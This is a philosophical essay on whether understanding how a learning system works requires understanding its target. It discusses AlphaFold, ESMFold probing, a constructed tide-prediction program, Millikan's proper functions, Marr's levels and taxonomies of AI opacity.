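# Does Understanding a Learning System Require Understanding What It Learns About?

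## Learning systems, their targets, and two things one can understand

A learning system is a system whose behaviour comes largely from data, through training or during use, rather than from rules its makers wrote. The most prominent kind is the neural network, which computes with many simple numerical units arranged in layers. People build a learning system to pick up regularities in some part of the world or some task, the system's target. The target might be the weather for a forecasting network, or skin lesions for a diagnostic one. Philosophers of science and researchers who analyse networks' internals want to understand how these systems work. One question is whether anyone can do so without also understanding the target.

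A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. A chain of a hundred amino acids has so many possible shapes that, according to Harvard Medicine (2024), a random search for the most stable one could take 10^52 years, yet many real proteins fold within a thousandth of a second. AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report a blind test in which AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Does knowing how AlphaFold works require knowing how proteins fold?

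The answer depends partly on what "how proteins fold" means. Soft Machines' *AI and the problems of protein folding* counts at least four problems under that name, including what shape a sequence folds into, what happens during folding, and why some proteins misfold. AlphaFold addresses the first. Biochemists have had a general idea about it since 1973, when Christian Anfinsen proposed that the sequence alone determines the folded state of lowest energy. Less is known about why and by what route a chain reaches that state. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025), a philosophical paper on AlphaFold, holds that nobody yet knows a general principle that explains how proteins fold in nature.

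### What training does

A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, most of which are weights on the connections between units. Write the network as a function M(x; θ), where x is an input, θ stands for all the parameters, and the output is a prediction ŷ. Before training, the prediction is worthless. Training needs a loss, which is a number that measures how far ŷ lies from the right answer y. The training program computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out in which direction a small change to each parameter would lower it, and makes that change:

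θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here L is the average loss on the batch, ∇L is its slope with respect to every parameter at once, and η is a small step size. Then the program takes another batch.

For AlphaFold, the right answers came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have worked out by experiment. The main loss lines up the predicted structure with the true one at one residue (one amino acid in the chain), measures how far every predicted atom lies from its true position, and repeats this for the other residues, with a cap on how much any single distance can count. Jumper and colleagues trained the network on about ten million samples in roughly a week, then fine-tuned it for four more days. The main loss scores finished structures, and none of the extra losses scores the route a chain takes through water to reach its shape, so if AlphaFold has learned anything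 about that route, it did so while being trained to do other things.

After training, the parameters of a network like this don't change, so only the activations (the intermediate values that the units compute for a given input) differ from one protein to the next. Unlike AlphaFold, some learning systems keep changing while people use them.

Fixed weights make a network easier to study. Jumper and colleagues froze their network's weights and trained a separate read-out module for each of the 48 blocks in its main trunk, to see what structure the network would have output if it had stopped at that block. Over four passes, this gave 192 intermediate structures. For one protein, the final shape appeared within the first few layers, but for a hard one, from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged pieces for almost its full depth. These structures are stages of a computation, and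 nothing in the experiment shows that they follow the steps by which a protein folds. For one large protein, some of the intermediate shapes are physically impossible.

### Why an open network still counts as a black box

AlphaFold's code is public, and anyone who has the trained weights can inspect all of them, yet people still call it a black box. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, attribute this opacity to the way learning systems are made. The makers of a traditional program determine what it will output, whereas the makers of a learning system specify only how it learns, and its outputs then depend on the data. Even someone who reads the parameters cannot easily match the activity of the units to anything a person would recognise in the data.

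The designers of AlphaFold can explain why parts of it are built as they are. For instance, they arranged some of its operations around triples of residues because distances in real space must obey the triangle inequality, which means that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. But they could not tell from the design how the trained network uses these operations to get from a particular sequence to a particular shape. The same is true of ESMFold, a related network that works from a single sequence. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) could inspect all of ESMFold, down to the activations of individual blocks, yet *Structure, Not Sequence* still introduces it as a black box whose internal computation is opaque.

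The usual definition of "opaque" in this literature comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing in 2009 about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque relative to an agent X at a time t just in case X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of the process. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, points out that opacity is relative to an agent and that only the relevant elements count. The same network can therefore be opaque to a hospital doctor and less so to the engineer who trained it. Because the definition also specifies a time, the network can be less opaque to the engineer next year than it is now.

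On a narrow reading of "relevant", which Boge takes from the philosopher Juan Durán, an element is relevant if it bears on whether the results are justified. A drug chemist who wants to know only whether AlphaFold's shapes are trustworthy might then get by with track records and blind tests, and the contents of the weights would hardly matter. Boge thinks this reading is too narrow, because many people want to understand the model or its outputs, and the elements they need for that are relevant too. That seems right, but it has the awkward consequence that nobody can say whether a network is opaque to someone without first saying what that person is trying to find out.

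The definition is also demanding, since one missing element is enough to fail it. Beisbart and Räz note that neural networks fail it because no human could follow all the computational steps in a reasonable time, in training or in use. A conventional weather simulation fails it for the same reason, even though its programmers know which equations of fluid motion they put in, so the number of steps can't be all that bothers people about neural networks. They also may not know how a network changes itself in response to data (how-opacity) or what it has learned from the data (what-opacity).

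### Having an explanation and being able to use it

Someone could know every element of a process and understand very little of it. For example, a person with a complete printout of AlphaFold's weights has a kind of knowledge, but explaining what they lack requires an account of understanding.

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart distils an account of explanatory understanding, which means understanding why something is the case, from several rival theories. A person who has it must have an explanation, which Beisbart treats as an argument that ends in a statement of the thing explained. The argument must also include something like a law of nature or a description of a cause or mechanism, and it must not contain irrelevant information. The explanation must be correct, though it may idealise heavily. The person must accept it, with some justification, and be able to work with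 it.

Alison Hills, whose 2016 account Beisbart uses, divides the last requirement into six abilities. Suppose that q explains p. A person who understands why p can follow someone else's explanation of p and explain it in their own words. They can infer p from q, and give q as the explanation when told p. They can also infer what would follow if q had been slightly different, and find the right explanation if p had been slightly different. A student with a good memory could perhaps manage the first four from a textbook sentence, but the last two take more than rote learning.

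One example is the beta hairpin, a stretch of protein chain that doubles back so that two strands lie side by side. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Two Stages of Folding* that attraction between oppositely charged amino acids on facing strands often stabilises such pairs. Let p be the proposition that a certain stretch holds together as a hairpin, and let q be the proposition that its facing strands carry opposite charges (with enough background chemistry to make this an explanation). A biochemist who understands why p can predict that if both strands carried the same charge, they would repel each other and the hairpin would be less stable. If she sees a hairpin that has come apart, she can name a change in charge as a possible reason.

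Henk de Regt argues in a 2017 book that a person understands a phenomenon when there is an explanation of it that fits the data, is internally consistent, and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to someone to the extent that they can draw inferences from it without doing the exact calculation. The biochemist meets this standard because she foresees the repulsion before anyone computes a force. Someone who could get the same answer only by running a simulation would not meet it on that basis, however accurate the simulation.

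The accounts differ on justification. Neither Hills nor de Regt requires it, and Hills explicitly denies that a person has to know that q explains p. Beisbart does require it, because it would be odd to credit someone with understanding when they have no reason to accept their own explanation. All the accounts, though, place understanding in what a person has and can do, not in how things seem to that person. J. D. Trout described the feeling of having understood as a special kind of intellectual satisfaction, and warned that it has accompanied many explanations that explain very little by current standards. A neat picture of a network's inner workings can surely produce the same feeling. So the feeling doesn't count here, and the test is whether the person can handle the neighbouring case.

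Abilities come in degrees, so understanding does too. There is also a looser kind, objectual understanding, which is a grasp of how the parts of a whole subject relate to one another. Some of this grasp is possible without any explanation. Beisbart and Räz suggest that objectual understanding may better suit research on interpreting neural networks, because people ask many kinds of questions about a network besides "why".

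### Two objects of understanding, and two claims

Now take the hairpin again, but let p be that ESMFold *outputs* a hairpin for a certain stretch. What explains that is something about activations and weights. Lu and colleagues found a direction in ESMFold's activations that separates positively from negatively charged amino acids. They then took proteins in which two helices flank a loop, and pushed the activations for one helix towards "positive" and those for the other towards "negative". The amino acids in the input stayed the same. In some of these cases the network now output a hairpin, mainly when the researchers intervened in its early blocks. When they pushed both strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge, the predicted strands moved about 10 ångströms apart. This is a neighbouring case of just the sort that Hills has in mind, except that it is a neighbouring case for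 a network. (It shows that charge can sway the output. It doesn't show that charge is what settles most hairpins in ESMFold.)

The two explanations share nearly all their vocabulary, but one is about molecules in water and the other is about numbers in a computer. Either could be wrong while the other was right. For example, a network might rely on charge for a hairpin that actually holds together for some other reason. *Phenomenon understanding* is a person's understanding of the target itself. *Model understanding* is a person's understanding of how the learning system works, including its internals (the weights, the activations and the computations they carry out).

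Philosophers of science drew a similar distinction well before AlphaFold. De Regt separates understanding a theory from understanding a phenomenon through it, and Michael Strevens does much the same. De Regt takes understanding a theory to mean being able to use it. But being able to use a learning system isn't enough for model understanding, since a biologist can use AlphaFold well every day with no idea what happens inside it.

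The **dependence claim** is that if a system's function is to learn about a target, nobody can understand how the system works without understanding that target. The **reverse claim** is that nobody can use a learning system to understand its target without understanding how the system works.

The first claim rests on an idea about what such systems are for, their proper function. It concerns understanding them, not building them. Beisbart describes a set of networks that Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 to forecast the weather. They were built with almost no scientific knowledge about the weather, yet their results were only slightly worse than those of a leading European forecasting model. These networks are not a counterexample, because the people who trained them might not understand how they work. But if phenomenon understanding of proteins has to include the general principle of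 folding that *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* reports as missing, the claim implies that nobody at present understands how AlphaFold works. If it takes only the sort of chemistry that explains a hairpin, plenty of people already meet the condition.

The second claim comes partly from de Regt's demand that understanding rest on intelligible means. Its best-known opponent, Emily Sullivan, argues that the obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target.

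The reverse claim covers only understanding that someone gets *from* the model, so despite its name it is not the strict converse of the dependence claim. The strict converse would say that anyone who understands protein folding understands AlphaFold, which is false because some biochemists understood folding before AlphaFold existed. The two claims are logically independent. Suppose that only people versed in protein chemistry ever make sense of AlphaFold's internals, while other scientists arrive at a theory of folding by studying its predictions and never look inside. Then the dependence claim holds and the reverse claim fails. Now suppose that an engineer who knows nothing about proteins works out everything AlphaFold does as pure mathematics, and that nobody manages to learn from the network why proteins fold without first mastering the engineer's account. In that case, the reverse claim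 holds and the dependence claim fails.

The two claims are consistent, but together they imply that no one could begin to understand a network's target by studying the network. To learn about folding from the network, one would first have to understand the network, which would require already understanding folding. One can probably avoid this problem by treating understanding as a matter of degree. A little understanding of proteins might be enough to understand a little of the network, which might then teach someone a little more about proteins.

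## The argument from what a learning system is for

One case for the dependence claim starts from the everyday thought that nobody fully understands a tool without knowing what it is for. Someone who had never heard of tinned food could measure every part of a can opener and still have no idea why it has a toothed wheel. For learning systems, the same thought gives an argument with three premises:

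1. The proper function of a learning system is to learn about its target.
2. To understand how a thing with a function works is to understand how it performs that function.
3. Understanding how a learning system performs its function requires grasping what the system has learned and why that is right about the target.

If all three premises are true, the dependence claim follows, but only for as much understanding of the target as the third premise requires. If AlphaFold has learned only which shapes go with which sequences, the argument gives no reason to think that understanding AlphaFold also requires knowing why some proteins misfold.

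No philosopher seems to have published this argument in full, so the version here is a reconstruction. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), Stuart observes that philosophers writing about AI and understanding have mostly asked how a scientist can use AI to explain a phenomenon, which is closer to the reverse of this argument's claim. Stuart argues that people who learn to work with an AI tool come to understand the tool first and its target only derivatively, which is nearly the opposite of the order this argument proposes.

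Each premise resembles a published claim. For the first, *Machine Learning and Theory Ladenness* (2024) divides a learning system into several parts, including a training engine, which lets the system learn from data, and a learned model, which represents statistical patterns and yields predictions about a "target-phenomenon". For the second, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that people should try to understand an intelligent system through the problem it developed to solve. They call this the teleological approach, and one of their examples is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year. This habit would lead one to expect a good spatial memory, and experimenters found that the bird's spatial memory is better than that of the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on stored seeds. For the third, the review *Interpretable Machine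 Learning in Physics* (2025) locates understanding in the connections between a model and its target, which researchers uncover by interpreting the concepts the model has learned.

These claims are all weaker than the premises they resemble. McCoy and colleagues don't expect a system's goals to explain all its properties, and the physics review is mainly about using networks to understand physics.

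### Having a function and failing at it

A heart pumps blood and makes a throbbing sound, but only the pumping is its function. According to the etiological view, which *Function and Teleology* sets out, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Car makers fit windshield wipers because wipers clear water, and natural selection has kept hearts because hearts pump.

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a definition of this historical kind, which she describes as very rough. A thing has F as its proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that actually did F, and it exists partly because they did. It also has F as its proper function if some device produced it whose own function was to bring about F, and which normally does so by producing things of that sort. (Functions of the latter kind are derived, and Roloff, in *The Indispensability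 of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, takes up a dispute over whether they cover traits that an animal acquires during its life.)

Millikan appeals to history to make sense of failure. A can opener too defective to open a can is still a can opener, and a diseased heart that can't pump still has pumping as its function. The philosopher Robert Cummins offers a rival notion, on which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Clouds then have the function of making rain within the water cycle, although they have no purpose, while a part that can't pump can't have pumping as its function. Cummins's notion is useful for analyzing how a system's parts contribute to what it does, but it can't account for a part that is supposed to do something and doesn't.

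We need Millikan's notion of function for learning systems because they often fail. A program that gets every tide wrong is still a tide predictor, and its outputs count as errors only because it is for predicting tides. This is a problem for the second premise, because nobody can understand how a thing performs a function that it doesn't perform. The premise should instead say that to understand how a thing with a function works is to understand how it performs the function or, if it doesn't, how it would and what prevents it.

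A failure counts as a defect only if it happens under the right conditions. Millikan's desk lamp gives no light under water or at 1000 degrees Fahrenheit, but nobody would call it broken for that. She argues that "normal conditions" can't simply mean average conditions, and that identifying them requires looking at the circumstances in which things of that kind did their job in the past. For a learning system, the nearest equivalent is probably the circumstances that produced its training data. If so, understanding the system is already modestly linked to understanding its target, because to say when the system is supposed to work, someone has to know which facts about the world stayed the same while the data came in.

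A newly trained network has no ancestors that did its job, so its function must come from something other than ancestry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (2004) defines an artefact as an object someone intentionally made for a certain purpose, and Preston, in *The Case of the Recalcitrant Prototype*, notes that philosophers commonly treat human intentions as necessary for an artefact to have a function. Millikan agrees that a can opener built on a completely new principle can be a can opener even if it doesn't work. *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* is more sceptical about applying biological ideas of function to artefacts, and recommends looking at how people reproduce and use objects. Use matters for networks because people often want them to do something their makers did not train them to do.

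According to *Produced to Use*, some philosophers go further and treat functions as the essences of artefacts. On that view, describing AlphaFold purely as arithmetic leaves out what makes it the thing it is. But one of Millikan's own examples can be used against this argument. She imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of a person that forms by cosmic accident, and she accepts that its heart has no function because it has the wrong history. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to print AlphaFold's exact weights, the resulting network would have learned nothing and would be for nothing. Yet anyone who could explain how AlphaFold gets from a sequence to a shape could explain this network too, since the two carry out the same computation. So function makes no difference to "how it works" in at least one sense of the phrase. A defender of the second premise could reply that, for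 the accidental network, we can explain only how some numbers come out, with nothing to make them right or wrong. That's true, but it concedes that explaining how the numbers come out doesn't require the function.

### Learning, predicting and pleasing the customer

The first premise is that a network's function is to learn. Its makers might say its function is to predict, and the company that sells it might say it is to satisfy customers. The argument's conclusion depends on which function is assumed.

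Suppose first that the function is to learn. The finished AlphaFold no longer learns, so the premise fits the network and its training program taken together. But the training rule is the same for every target. A person can understand that rule without knowing whether the data came from proteins or from tides, though they won't know what ended up in the weights. Reading "to learn" literally therefore weakens the case for the dependence claim. The premise supports the claim better if it means that the system is supposed to have learned something about the target and to use it.

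If the function is to predict, the target sets the standard of success, because whether a prediction is right depends on what happens in the world. But a printed tide table also predicts, and one can see how it gives tomorrow's high water just by finding tomorrow's row. A network that had merely stored its training examples would be much like the table. So on this answer the third premise holds only for systems that predict by using some regularity they have learned, and researchers have to find out case by case whether a network does that.

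If the function is to satisfy customers, the network has to get right what customers want, so by this argument understanding the network requires understanding people. Often satisfying customers doesn't conflict with predicting accurately. A harbour master may buy a tide program because it is accurate, and it may be accurate because it has learned the rhythm of the tides. The two functions can diverge when customers can't check the program's accuracy. If people kept paying for a program because its forecasts were reassuring, and the company kept producing new versions for that reason, then on the etiological view reassurance would become the function of the later versions.

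Large language models are a real case in which these answers differ. Their makers first train them to predict the next word of Internet text, then to behave in ways that people prefer, a phase called instruction tuning. Users then ask them to translate, write code or do sums. McCoy and colleagues argue that the original task leaves traces in the system whatever people later use it for. They compare this to the human spine, which evolved in four-legged animals and causes problems for a species that walks upright.

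"Embers of Autoregression" predicted from the training task that a language model would do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. The paper tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, but got the answer wrong when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. The first formula is common on the Internet because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Newer models have replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the method of predicting a model's behavior from its training task still bears on the argument.

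McCoy and colleagues needed to know little about ciphers beyond how they work to foresee these failures, but they did need to know about Internet text, for example that the cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over 100 times more common there than the one that shifts it by 12. Someone who took decoding to be the model's function would have studied the wrong target. Their choice of function is open to question because they left instruction tuning out of the analysis, conjecturing that the much longer phase of next-word prediction shapes a model more. Their results are good evidence that knowing the target helps people predict where a system will fail. But they studied only the models' answers, so the results don't settle whether someone could understand a system's internals without that knowledge.

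### A program that predicts tides

A constructed example, much simpler than any neural network, makes it easier to see what knowledge of the target adds. Suppose that a gauge in a harbour records the height of the water every hour for a year, and that an engineer writes a program to fit the record with two waves:

h(t) = h₀ + a cos(2πt/P − φ) + b cos(2πt/Q − ψ)

Here h is the height of the water at time t, h₀ is the average level, a and b are the sizes of the two waves, P and Q are their periods, and φ and ψ set when each wave peaks. The program adjusts all seven numbers to minimize the squared differences between h(t) and the record. It arrives at P = 12.42 hours, Q = 12.00 hours, a = 2.0 metres and b = 0.7 metres. The engineer didn't write in these values, so the program is a tiny learning system.

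Because the periods differ slightly, the waves drift in and out of step. When they peak together, high water stands 2.7 metres above the average level, and when they oppose each other it reaches only about 1.3 metres. The time from one coincidence to the next is

1 / (1/Q − 1/P) ≈ 354.4 hours ≈ 14.77 days

(using the less rounded value P = 12.4206 hours). The large tides are spring tides and the small ones are neap tides.

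Three people deal with this program. The *operator* can run it, change its output from metres to feet, and refit it to a new year of data, but has never looked at the seven numbers. Stuart would probably say that the operator has pragmatic understanding of the program. A person has this kind of understanding of a system when they have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for their own goals, and deserve credit for gaining those skills. The operator can predict any tide, but only by running the program. Asked why next Tuesday's tide is so high, the operator can say only that the program gives that figure. The operator can foresee failures only from the program's track record, for example by noticing that its predictions went wrong in stormy weeks last winter.

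The *analyst* has read off the periods and the other numbers, but doesn't know that the Moon has anything to do with the sea. The analyst can explain that the program gives a high figure for Tuesday because the two waves are then in step, and can predict the next spring tide on paper. The analyst can also handle neighbouring cases of the kind that Hills asks for, such as working out that if Q were 12.10 hours, spring tides would come about every 19.5 days. From the mathematics alone, the analyst can foresee some failures, for instance that the program could hardly separate the two waves using a record of only a few days. But the analyst can't say why the periods have these values, or whether they would hold in the next harbour along the coast.

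The *oceanographer* has read off the same numbers and also knows about the Moon and the Sun. To a first approximation, each raises two bulges in the sea, on opposite sides of the Earth, and a harbour passes through both bulges as the Earth turns. The Earth takes 24 hours to turn once relative to the Sun, so the Sun's wave has a period of 12.00 hours. The Moon moves along its orbit in the meantime, so the Earth takes about 24.84 hours to turn once relative to the Moon, and the Moon's wave has a period of half that, 12.42 hours. The two waves reinforce each other around new moon and full moon, when the Sun, Moon and Earth are in line. This happens twice in each 29.53-day cycle of the Moon's phases, or every 14.77 days.

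So the oceanographer can tell that the program's periods will carry over to another harbour, because they are set by the motions of the Earth, Moon and Sun, but that the sizes and timings of the waves won't, because they depend on the coast and the sea bed. A new barrier across the harbour mouth could change those sizes and timings suddenly. The oceanographer can also foresee a problem that one year of data doesn't reveal. The tilt of the Moon's orbit relative to the equator varies over 18.6 years, which changes the size of the lunar wave by a few per cent, so a program that fitted one year well will gradually fit less well.

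The three also differ in what they could tell about a malfunction. Suppose the gauge's clock had been running 1% slow. The program would then have settled on 12.30 and 11.88 hours. Its function would still be to predict tides, but it would do so badly. The operator would find out when the predictions started to miss. The analyst could describe the faulty program as precisely as the good one, but would have no reason to suspect a fault. The oceanographer would see the fault at once, because the solar wave has to take 12.00 hours, and could even guess that the clock was the cause, because both periods are short by the same proportion.

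### Three strengths of the claim

The dependence claim could mean at least three things, and the tide program has different implications for each. In its strongest form, the claim is that someone who doesn't understand the target has no understanding at all of how the system works. The analyst is a counterexample. A defender might say that in reading off the periods, the analyst has already come to understand something about tides. But if the engineer had removed every label from the program, so that the analyst didn't know whether h was the height of water or the price of fish, the analyst could still explain why the output is large on Tuesday and work out what would follow from a different value of Q.

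The same is true of a pocket calculator, whose target is arithmetic. A technician who had never learned arithmetic could still trace every circuit and work out which segments of the display will light up after any series of key presses. It would be odd to say that this technician doesn't understand at all how the calculator works.

A more moderate claim is that someone who doesn't understand the target understands the system *less well*. The calculator supports this. Where the technician sees a long list of switches, a person who knows arithmetic sees a circuit that carries a one into the next column, and can replace much of the list with a rule. If the calculator shows 54 for 7 × 8, the technician can explain why those segments lit up without knowing that the answer is wrong. The loss is smaller with the tide program, because a person can keep seven numbers and two waves in mind without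 knowing astronomy. The analyst mostly misses why the numbers are what they are and how long they will stay right. This suggests that knowledge of the target matters more as the system gets bigger, though two toy cases can't establish that.

The remaining version, and the safest of the three, is that nobody can explain the system's *success* without understanding the target. Suppose that the 12-hour wave in the harbour came from a lock keeper who releases water at noon and midnight every day, rather than from the Sun. The program could have the same seven numbers and the same record of accuracy, but it would succeed for a different reason, and it would fail in a different way when the lock keeper changed the schedule. Nothing inside the program distinguishes the two cases, so examining the program alone can't explain why it works. Similarly, explaining why the calculator's answers are right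 requires understanding the rules that make them right, but the rules of school arithmetic are enough, and no knowledge of proofs in number theory is needed.

The safest version is close to true by definition. Success is a match between a system's outputs and its target, so any explanation of success has to mention both. But this version leaves open whether explaining success is part of understanding how a system works, which depends on the level at which one describes the system.

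The calculator is also awkward for the argument, because it fares much like the tide program even though nobody trained it. The premises seem about as plausible if we replace "learn about its target" with "do arithmetic". So the argument applies to anything whose function concerns some subject matter, and learning plays no special part in it. Learning does make a practical difference, though. A calculator's designers had to know arithmetic to build it into the circuits, so at least somebody has the understanding that the argument requires. A learning system's internals can contain regularities that nobody has ever understood.

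In 2017 the blogger Peter McCluskey wrote that he thought a fully trained neural network is hard to understand mostly because the information it encodes is complex, and partly because designers often pursue goals unrelated to making it understandable. He compared networks with the tax code. This was a judgement not based on measurements, and it assumes that a network's weights encode something about the target, although *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) points out that weights have no counterpart in the phenomenon. If McCluskey is right, much of the work of understanding a large network lies in understanding complicated regularities, and a person who already knows them has a head start. That favours the moderate claim. But besides the pull of the Moon, a network may also encode a slow clock or a lock keeper's habits, and astronomy would help with those only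 by showing that they don't belong to the tides.

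## What counts as knowing how a system works

The argument's second premise is that understanding how a thing with a function works means understanding how it performs that function. But people use "how it works" for several kinds of knowledge, some of which have little to do with function.

A well-known way of sorting these kinds of knowledge comes from the neuroscience of vision. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, describes three levels at which one has to understand any machine that processes information. The top level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The middle level covers the procedure the machine follows and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The bottom level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr calls the top level "computational theory", which is confusing because it has little to do with computers.

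### The cash register

Marr illustrates his three levels with a cash register. At the bottom level, it is wires and transistors. At the middle level, it is a procedure for adding numbers. The teaching notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* describe this procedure as adding the least significant digits first and carrying if the sum exceeds 9. At the top level, the register computes a sum, and the question is why it should add the prices instead of, for example, multiplying them.

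The answer comes from facts about purchases. A customer who buys nothing owes nothing. The order in which the cashier picks up the goods doesn't change the bill, and neither does splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. A customer who buys something and returns it for a refund has spent nothing overall. These are the rules of zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and addition satisfies all four.

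Some other operations also satisfy all four rules. For example, the register could combine prices a and b as ∛(a³ + b³), but two items at £1 each would then cost about £1.26 in total. To rule this out, we also need to know that a second item adds its full price to the bill.

None of these facts is about the register, and nobody could discover them by examining it. They also aren't true in every shop. If a shop sells three tins for the price of two, a customer who splits three tins between two piles pays more than if they were bought together. In that shop, a register that only adds gives the wrong total for three tins bought together, although its wiring hasn't changed.

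The dependence claim is therefore strong at the top level, but only because of the "why". A mathematician who had never heard of money could work out that the register adds, and could know far more about addition than any shopkeeper. (The philosopher Frances Egan reads the top level as purely mathematical, which would leave facts about shops out of it.)

Marr also describes a real system, the housefly's visual control of flight, which Werner Reichardt's group spent 14 years working out. When a small object moves across the fly's field of view, the fly turns to track it according to the rule

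R = D(ψ) − r(ψ)ψ̇

Here ψ is the direction of the object as the fly sees it, ψ̇ is how fast that direction is changing, and R is the visual input to the system that turns the fly left or right. The term D keeps the object in the centre of the fly's view, and r is roughly constant. Someone who knows this equation can predict how the fly will turn without knowing what flies chase, but can't explain why the numbers in the equation have the values they do. Those values let a fly intercept another fly a few inches away, but they wouldn't work for an elephant 100 yards away.

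At the two lower levels, the dependence claim is much weaker. The procedure for carrying digits is the same whether the numbers are prices or votes, and a person can trace the transistors without knowing arithmetic, as with the pocket calculator's circuits. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, and that some phenomena need explaining at just one or two of them. For example, the afterimage that follows a bright light comes mainly from the physical mechanisms of vision.

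Even so, the choice of algorithm depends partly on the problem to be solved, as Marr (1976) noted in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*. Before 1971, a British cash register had to carry at 12, from pence to shillings, and at 20, from shillings to pounds. A technician who didn't know the currency could describe those carries perfectly but couldn't explain why they happened at 12 and 20.

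Marr made a stronger claim, that nobody can explain perception from neurons alone, any more than they could work out how birds fly by examining nothing but feathers. He argued that nobody who thinks only about neurons will understand stereopsis, the ability to judge depth from small differences between the images in the two eyes. The brain has to match each spot in one image with the right spot in the other, and most of the possible matches are wrong. Two facts about the world narrow them down. A spot on a surface is in only one place at a time, so it should get only one match (uniqueness). Surfaces are mostly smooth, so neighbouring spots should lie at similar depths (continuity).

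This is convincing for stereopsis, because explaining how people judge depth correctly means explaining a success. It is less convincing for the neurons, because Marr granted that one can understand how cells in the early visual system behave by studying their wiring. He explained why they respond to the patterns they do using mathematics that isn't specifically about the visible world.

So the second premise is true if "how it works" includes the "why" of the top level, and false if it covers only procedures and parts. Ordinary usage allows both readings.

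With a trained network, the top level is also harder to reach. The designers of a cash register know from the start what it should compute and why, whereas AlphaFold's designers specified a loss function and left much of the rest to training. Anyone who reads the training set-up can tell what goes into the network and what should come out, but not why the sequences of related proteins help. They help because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across species are probably close together. Someone who didn't know this could describe exactly how the network compares related sequences without understanding why the comparison is useful.

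### Which kinds of opacity need knowledge of the target

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022), Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the code ran on particular hardware with particular data. A programmer could have all three kinds of knowledge about a cash register without ever having been in a shop.

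Run transparency is the doubtful case, because it includes the data. Creel wants transparency partly because opacity makes it hard to detect artefacts, which are results that come from the instruments or the computation rather than the phenomenon. A full record of a run shows which data went in, but recognising that some of them are wrong can require knowledge of the target, as it did with the slow clock on the tide gauge.

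Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, object that Creel's kinds of transparency all concern a system's inner structure and functioning, and leave out things that people outside computer science may consider essential. They propose their own three kinds of opacity.

A system has *access opacity* for someone who can't locate the parts that matter for explaining, predicting and controlling its behaviour, or can't tell what role those parts play. Facchini and Termine name three causes: the makers keep details secret, the person lacks the relevant skills, or the system is too complex. One can deal with these by publishing the code, studying computer science and building better tools, none of which requires knowing much about the target. The training data are again an exception, since someone may have every file and still be unable to check whether the data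 are reliable. (If a system trained in an open environment such as the web, it may be practically impossible even to find out which data influenced it.)

*Link opacity* affects scientists who use a system to study a phenomenon. It occurs when the system gives them too little information about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind that phenomenon. In Facchini and Termine's example about causes, someone can learn from observations alone what to expect if they *see* salt in the water. But they need causal hypotheses from outside the data to work out what would happen if they *added* salt, or what would have happened if they had added it earlier. The predictive systems that Facchini and Termine discuss don't produce such hypotheses, so a person who knows something about the target has to supply them. A scientist facing link opacity may understand the system well but lack phenomenon understanding,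 so this kind of opacity is more relevant to the reverse claim.

*Semantic opacity* matters most for the dependence claim. It occurs when someone can't give a meaning to what a model has stored or to the steps it goes through. A rule-based program stores sentences whose terms refer to things, but according to Facchini and Termine, the weights of a deep network have only an instrumental meaning, as the values that minimise the prediction error. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, argues that the problem arises because computers can model a huge range of phenomena with the same small stock of operations. You therefore can't tell from the operations what a given model is a model of, and interpreting it takes resources from outside the model. If Greif is right, nobody can remove semantic opacity without some knowledge of the target.

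Facchini and Termine hold that the meaning of what a model has learned isn't directly relevant to how the model functions. They also hold that their three kinds of opacity are logically independent, although one can contribute to another. This seems right for a small system like the tide program, but meaning and functioning are harder to separate in a large network.

In the one-letter code that biologists use for sequences, the positively charged amino acids are mainly K and R, and the negatively charged ones are D and E. Someone who knew no chemistry could therefore describe the charge direction that Lu and colleagues found in ESMFold's activations exactly, as one that separates K and R from D and E. But unlike a chemist, they would have no reason to expect that pushing two facing strands towards the same end of this direction would drive the predicted strands apart. They could discover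 this by trying it, but it would be just one more fact on a list.

### What a user needs, and what a user can borrow

Facchini and Termine hold that a system's opacity varies with a person's background and purpose. In their example, a molecular biologist who wants to use AI to predict cancer will probably be content with a general description of the functions that the system computes. A computer scientist who has to check the training procedure or the learned model may also want details about the algorithms, the programs and even the hardware. If the biologist instead wants to understand how mutations lead to a disease, both a deep network and a simple decision tree (a branching series of questions) become opaque, because neither shows the mechanism. Researchers who study human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks also suggest how something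 like a brain could do the processing.

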